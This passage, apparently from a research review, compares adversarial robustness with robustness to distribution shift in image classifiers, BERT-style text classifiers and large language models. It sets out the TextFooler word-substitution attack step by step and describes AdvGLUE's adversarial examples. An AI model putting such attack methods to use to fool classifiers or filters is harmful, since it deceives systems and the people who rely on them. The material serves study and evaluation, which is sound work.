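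One of the 36 models in the study is CLIP's ViT-L/14, which gradient attacks reduce to zero accuracy on ImageNet. Zimmerli leaves gradient attacks to future work, but cites separate research in which adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks improved under AutoAttack with more data and larger models, levelling off near 90%. Because those networks were trained against attacks, the result doesn't show that scale alone would help.

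The study also uses the term "adversarial fine-tuning" loosely. Zimmerli put geometric masks on half of the training images and fine-tuned ResNet-50s on the masked and unmasked images together, without searching for the most damaging mask. The networks handled new mask shapes but not new colours.

### How budgets and norms change the ranking

Even with genuine attacks, which model is more robust can depend on the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 published defences with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a picture, instead of the worst change within a fixed budget. If $d(x)$ is the size of the smallest successful change that any of several attacks finds for picture $x$, then robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of pictures with $d(x)>\epsilon$. One set of searches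 therefore gives an estimate for every budget.

The resulting curves sometimes cross, so a defence that leads at a small budget can fall behind at a larger one. When Scionis and colleagues re-ranked the defences with AutoAttack at a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2 attacks. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L-infinity attacks.

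The norm matters even more. These are the robust accuracies of three CIFAR-10 networks under the strongest combination of minimum-norm attacks, with budgets of 12 for L1 (the sum of absolute changes), 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity:

| Network trained against | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L-infinity | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

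Each network is the most robust under the norm it was trained against. Someone who tested only L-infinity attacks would rank the third network far above the others and miss its near-total failure under L1.

Attack strength makes less difference if the comparison starts from AutoAttack. At the standard budgets, the new combination lowered robust accuracy under L2 by an average of 1.5 points relative to AutoAttack on the 13 defences held out from its design. The largest reduction was from 20.3% to 15.5%, for one ImageNet network. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. Plain PGD is a weaker starting point, and the averaged PGD scores in the 204-model comparison also combine budgets of very different sizes.

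A different perturbation budget or a stronger attack could change the correlation between resistance to attack and accuracy on new photographs, particularly among adversarially trained models with similar scores. Either change is much less likely to close the gap between those models and normally trained ones, which have almost no accuracy under attack at the standard budgets.

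## Do the two come apart in text classifiers?

Pre-trained models such as BERT lose little accuracy on texts from a new source, but a program that swaps a few words can make them misclassify most texts. Text classifiers, like image classifiers, can therefore be robust to natural shift without being robust to attack, though the separation is less clear than in images. BERT is slightly harder to attack than the older models it replaced, and current language models that do well on attacked text tend to do well on restyled text too. An attack is also harder to define for text, because changing words can change the correct answer.

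### Attacks without an Lp budget

Text is discrete, so an attacker who wants to send real text has to swap whole words or characters, and needs some rule other than an Lp budget to keep the true label the same.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use a minimum similarity. For a text $X$ and a model $F$, an altered text $X_{\mathrm{adv}}$ must satisfy

$$F(X_{\mathrm{adv}}) \neq F(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\mathrm{adv}}, X) \ge \epsilon.$$

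Here a larger $\epsilon$ restricts the attacker more, the opposite of an Lp budget. Their attack, TextFooler, needs only the model's confidence scores.

1. Delete each word in turn and see how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. Rank the words by this, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. For the top word, find up to 50 likely synonyms, using word embeddings built for that purpose.
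3. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
4. Try each one in the text, and discard it if a separate sentence-encoding model puts the similarity below $\epsilon$.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, use the one that preserves the most similarity and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the confidence most, and move on to the next word.

The similarity score is only a proxy for meaning. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from the statement that a kid in a red hat is running. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the first of these sentences means it no longer follows, so a model is right to change its answer.

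They asked people to label 100 attacked examples from each of two datasets. The labels matched those of the original texts for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of entailment pairs. Invalid examples therefore inflate the attack's success, but not by enough to explain it. BERT's accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. Even if 15% of the successful attacks had changed the correct answer, the corrected accuracy would be only about 17%.

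### Pre-trained models on texts from new sources

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven datasets with realistic shifts. They created the shifts by splitting a dataset, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine, or by pairing two similar datasets. Five of the seven datasets test classification, one tests sentence similarity, and one tests reading comprehension.

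The clearest results come from models trained on IMDb (long film reviews by amateurs) and tested on SST-2 (short extracts from expert film reviews). The older models in the table feed fixed word embeddings (word2vec or GloVe) into either an LSTM, which processes a text word by word, or a convolutional network.

| Model | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3% | 79.9% |
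| Convolutional network, word2vec | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| BERT Large | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% |

Higher standard accuracy can't explain most of this, because BERT Base beats the convolutional network by only 0.8 points on IMDb and 4.6 points on SST-2. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't fit a trend line, but these results are close to a direct comparison of effective robustness.

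In the second example, BERT Base learned textual entailment from telephone transcripts. It scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. BERT therefore handles this shift, but we can't tell whether older models fail on it, because the detailed results for this task cover only pre-trained models. Some of the seven shifts are evidently mild, since even the convolutional network with word2vec never lost more than 2.6 points when the cuisine changed in restaurant reviews.

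Larger models were not always more robust. BERT Large and BERT Base both lost 4.3 points from IMDb to SST-2, and in the other direction the larger model lost more (5.3 points against 4.4). RoBERTa, which had more pre-training data than BERT, lost 2.8. Hendrycks and colleagues think that varied pre-training data is part of the explanation. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since GloVe's embeddings were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT was pre-trained on about 3 billion.

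They deliberately left out adversarial examples, which they considered often remote from real-world performance. Their finding that pre-trained models are "far more robust" therefore applies only to new sources of text.

### The same models under word substitution

Jin and colleagues attacked the same kinds of model on the same film reviews. The two studies trained their models separately, but the models' accuracies on unattacked IMDb reviews are within about two percentage points of each other.

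| Model | IMDb, unattacked | SST-2, new source | IMDb, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, GloVe | 91.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3% | 79.9% | 0.3% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% | 13.6% |

BERT's accuracy drops about 4 points on reviews from a new source and 77 points under an attack that changes only 6.1% of the words. It is clearly robust to this natural shift without being very resistant to attack.

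BERT nevertheless does better than the older models in both columns. On single film-review sentences, its accuracy under attack is 11.5%, compared with about 3% for the older models. The advantage disappears on the entailment task with image captions, where BERT scores 4.0% under attack and the two older models score 3.5% and 5.1%. Pre-training may therefore improve robustness to attack a little, but far less than it improves robustness to new sources.

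The damage depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the changes. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked those words at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on the film-review sentences. They still chose replacements to mislead the model, so wholly random synonyms would presumably do even less harm.

Training BERT on TextFooler's adversarial examples as well as the original data raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on entailment. Jin and colleagues did not test whether this also helped on texts from new sources. Yi and colleagues found gains of one or two points on such texts after perturbing BERT's embeddings during training.

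The choice of attack can also determine whether a change in training appears to raise or lower robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), training BERT on one dataset before training it on another raised its accuracy on the second from 78.0% to 80.8% without an attack and from 26.0% to 29.0% under TextFooler, but lowered it from 58.2% to 54.2% under a milder attack called A2T.

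### AdvGLUE and its checks on meaning

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a fixed test set with much stricter checks. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks include sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and several forms of entailment. Wang and colleagues used 14 kinds of attack and filtered the automatically generated examples in two stages.

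- An example had to fool three models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas), not only the one it was made for. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words.
- Five people then labelled each surviving example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original.

About 90% of the examples failed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to changed meanings and misled annotators, but their breakdown shows that the automatic stage removed 60 to 80%, mostly for reasons unrelated to validity, such as failing to fool another model. Of the examples that people saw, 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20 to 30% because they agreed on a different label. So 50 to 70% of those examples were ambiguous or wrong. That is still much worse than Jin and colleagues' label checks suggest, though the annotators' tasks differed between the two studies.

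The problem persists in *DecisionRobust* (2026), which tests decision models on altered text and images and reports that label checks exclude many apparent successes.

Even with the invalid examples removed, accuracy fell a long way:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 85.8% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa Large | 91.4% | 50.2% |
| ELECTRA Large | 93.2% | 41.7% |
| DeBERTa Large | 92.7% | 60.9% |

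BERT scores below chance partly because Wang and colleagues kept the examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, much as ImageNet-A keeps photographs that fooled a ResNet-50. Selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, since ELECTRA wasn't used in the filtering and still scored lower than RoBERTa. But AdvGLUE also uses the same examples for every model, so for a new model it mostly measures whether that model shares other models' weaknesses.

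Robust training methods gave mixed results. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score from 50.2% to 53.7% but lowered BERT's from 33.7% to 30.3%.

About a third of AdvGLUE consists of distracting additions, such as a random web address or "and true is true" repeated five times, and of examples that people wrote or built from templates. The rest comes from automatic word or syntax changes. Models did worst on the human-made examples. Some of the material in that third comes from StressTest, a collection that other researchers use to measure performance on shifted data. The same kind of test can therefore count as a measure of adversarial robustness or of robustness to distribution shift.

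### More data, less data and both kinds of robustness

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured in-domain accuracy, out-of-domain accuracy and resistance to altered inputs on the same models. One of their three tasks was entailment, with a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. They compared ordinary training with four alternatives:

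- adding a second dataset, drawn from other genres of text;
- augmenting the data with randomly edited copies of its sentences;
- debiasing, which changes the training method so that the model relies less on known shortcuts;
- filtering, which discards the 90% of examples that simple classifiers find easiest, on the theory that easy examples contain shortcuts.

For out-of-domain accuracy, they averaged ten scores from three collections: a set of diagnostic questions, StressTest, and HANS, whose sentence pairs are built to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap. They measured adversarial robustness by accuracy after six predefined kinds of edit, such as swapped characters or synonyms, and by the average number of queries the BAE attack needed to fool the model.

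| Training | SNLI | Out-of-domain | After predefined edits | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 53.6 |
| Second dataset | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 54.4 |
| Augmentation | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 55.1 |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 54.8 |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 51.1 |

Gokhale and colleagues concluded that more data helps both kinds of robustness. Both did improve in their results, but the gains in adversarial robustness were tiny. Accuracy after adversarial edits rose by about a third of a percentage point, and attacks needed one or two more queries. They acknowledge that this improvement is marginal.

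Filtering gave the best out-of-domain score and by far the worst score after edits, but lower accuracy in general is enough to explain the latter. Filtering cut ordinary SNLI accuracy by 27 points and accuracy after edits by 15. The filtered model even scored slightly higher on edited sentences than on unedited ones, which suggests that the two figures may not come from the same examples. The query count is better evidence of weaker resistance, because it comes from a real search for errors, but it fell by only about 5%.

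The out-of-domain gain from filtering comes entirely from HANS, where the filtered model improved by 6 to 18 points on each of three subsets, while its average over the other seven scores fell very slightly. On the study's other two tasks, question answering and handwritten digits, filtering lowered both kinds of robustness.

These results are evidence against the view that the two kinds of robustness are completely separate, since training data can affect both scores, but they don't show that one produces the other. Also, most of the out-of-domain sets are purpose-built challenges rather than ordinary text from a new source.

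Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, studied wrong labels in the training set, which they call noisy data. They flipped a share of the training labels in two film-review datasets and left the test texts unchanged. In their summary table, the transformers fell from 94.3% to 80.4% when 30% of the labels were flipped, while the LSTMs fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%.

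The summary exaggerates the difference. The 80.4% matches the score of BERT Base alone in the model-by-model results. BERT Large still reaches 88.0% and RoBERTa 88.7%, both higher than either LSTM, although the transformers lose more accuracy than the LSTMs. Bad training labels are also a different problem from attacked or unfamiliar inputs, so the study only shows that the advantage of pre-training doesn't extend to every kind of robustness.

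### Current language models on both measures

In the largest recent comparison, *aiXamine* (2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues tested 121 large language models. The adversarial score combines 576 prompts from AdvGLUE with about 38,000 from AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) describes AdvGLUE++ as containing GLUE examples altered by TextFooler and two other attacks. The shifted-data score uses 9,592 sentiment examples that were either rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry or tweets, or altered with typos and similar changes.

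The two scores have a correlation of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83). This is much higher than the near-zero correlation that Taori and colleagues found between resistance to attack and effective robustness on new photographs.

The two scores are not directly comparable, though. The restyled sentences are a synthetic shift, and the attacks are fixed examples made against other models. Neither score is adjusted for accuracy on ordinary text, and higher accuracy there can raise both. *Decomposed Trust* measures the drop from GLUE to AdvGLUE++, which at least accounts for ordinary accuracy, but Deniz and colleagues report no such measurement.

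A few models with very low scores also strengthen the correlation. Across the 42 models in Deniz and colleagues' extended results, the correlation is about 0.86. It drops to about 0.59 without two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs). The lower-scoring of the two, based on Llama 3.1 8B, gets 2.6% on attacked text and 10.0% on restyled text, while the original Llama model gets 56.9% and 79.4%.

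Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the distillation method, which they argue makes a model overconfident and therefore brittle. They found the distilled model's internal representations of attacked sentences had almost nothing in common with the original's. But guessing would score about 50% on a two-way sentiment test, so a score of 10% probably means the model often failed to give a usable answer. The test cut off responses at 2,048 tokens, which may be too few for a model trained to reason at length. If so, part of the correlation reflects failures to answer in the required form.

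The relationship also depends on the task. Across 20 of the strongest models, accuracy on the attacked sentiment sentences in AdvGLUE++ correlates at about 0.90 with accuracy on the restyled sentences, which also test sentiment. Accuracy on the attacked entailment pairs from MNLI correlates with accuracy on the restyled sentences at about −0.2. If a general resistance to attack carried over to shifted text, we would expect this correlation to be positive too. Skill at sentiment classification seems a likelier explanation for much of the link between accuracy on attacked and shifted text.

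A model can be strong on one measure and weak on the other. One distilled model scores 89.4% on restyled text, almost the same as GPT-5 mini's 89.5%, but only 38.7% on attacked text, where GPT-5 mini scores 71.6%. Llama 3.2 3B beats the larger Llama 3.1 8B by almost 7 points on restyled text but trails it by 13 on attacked text.
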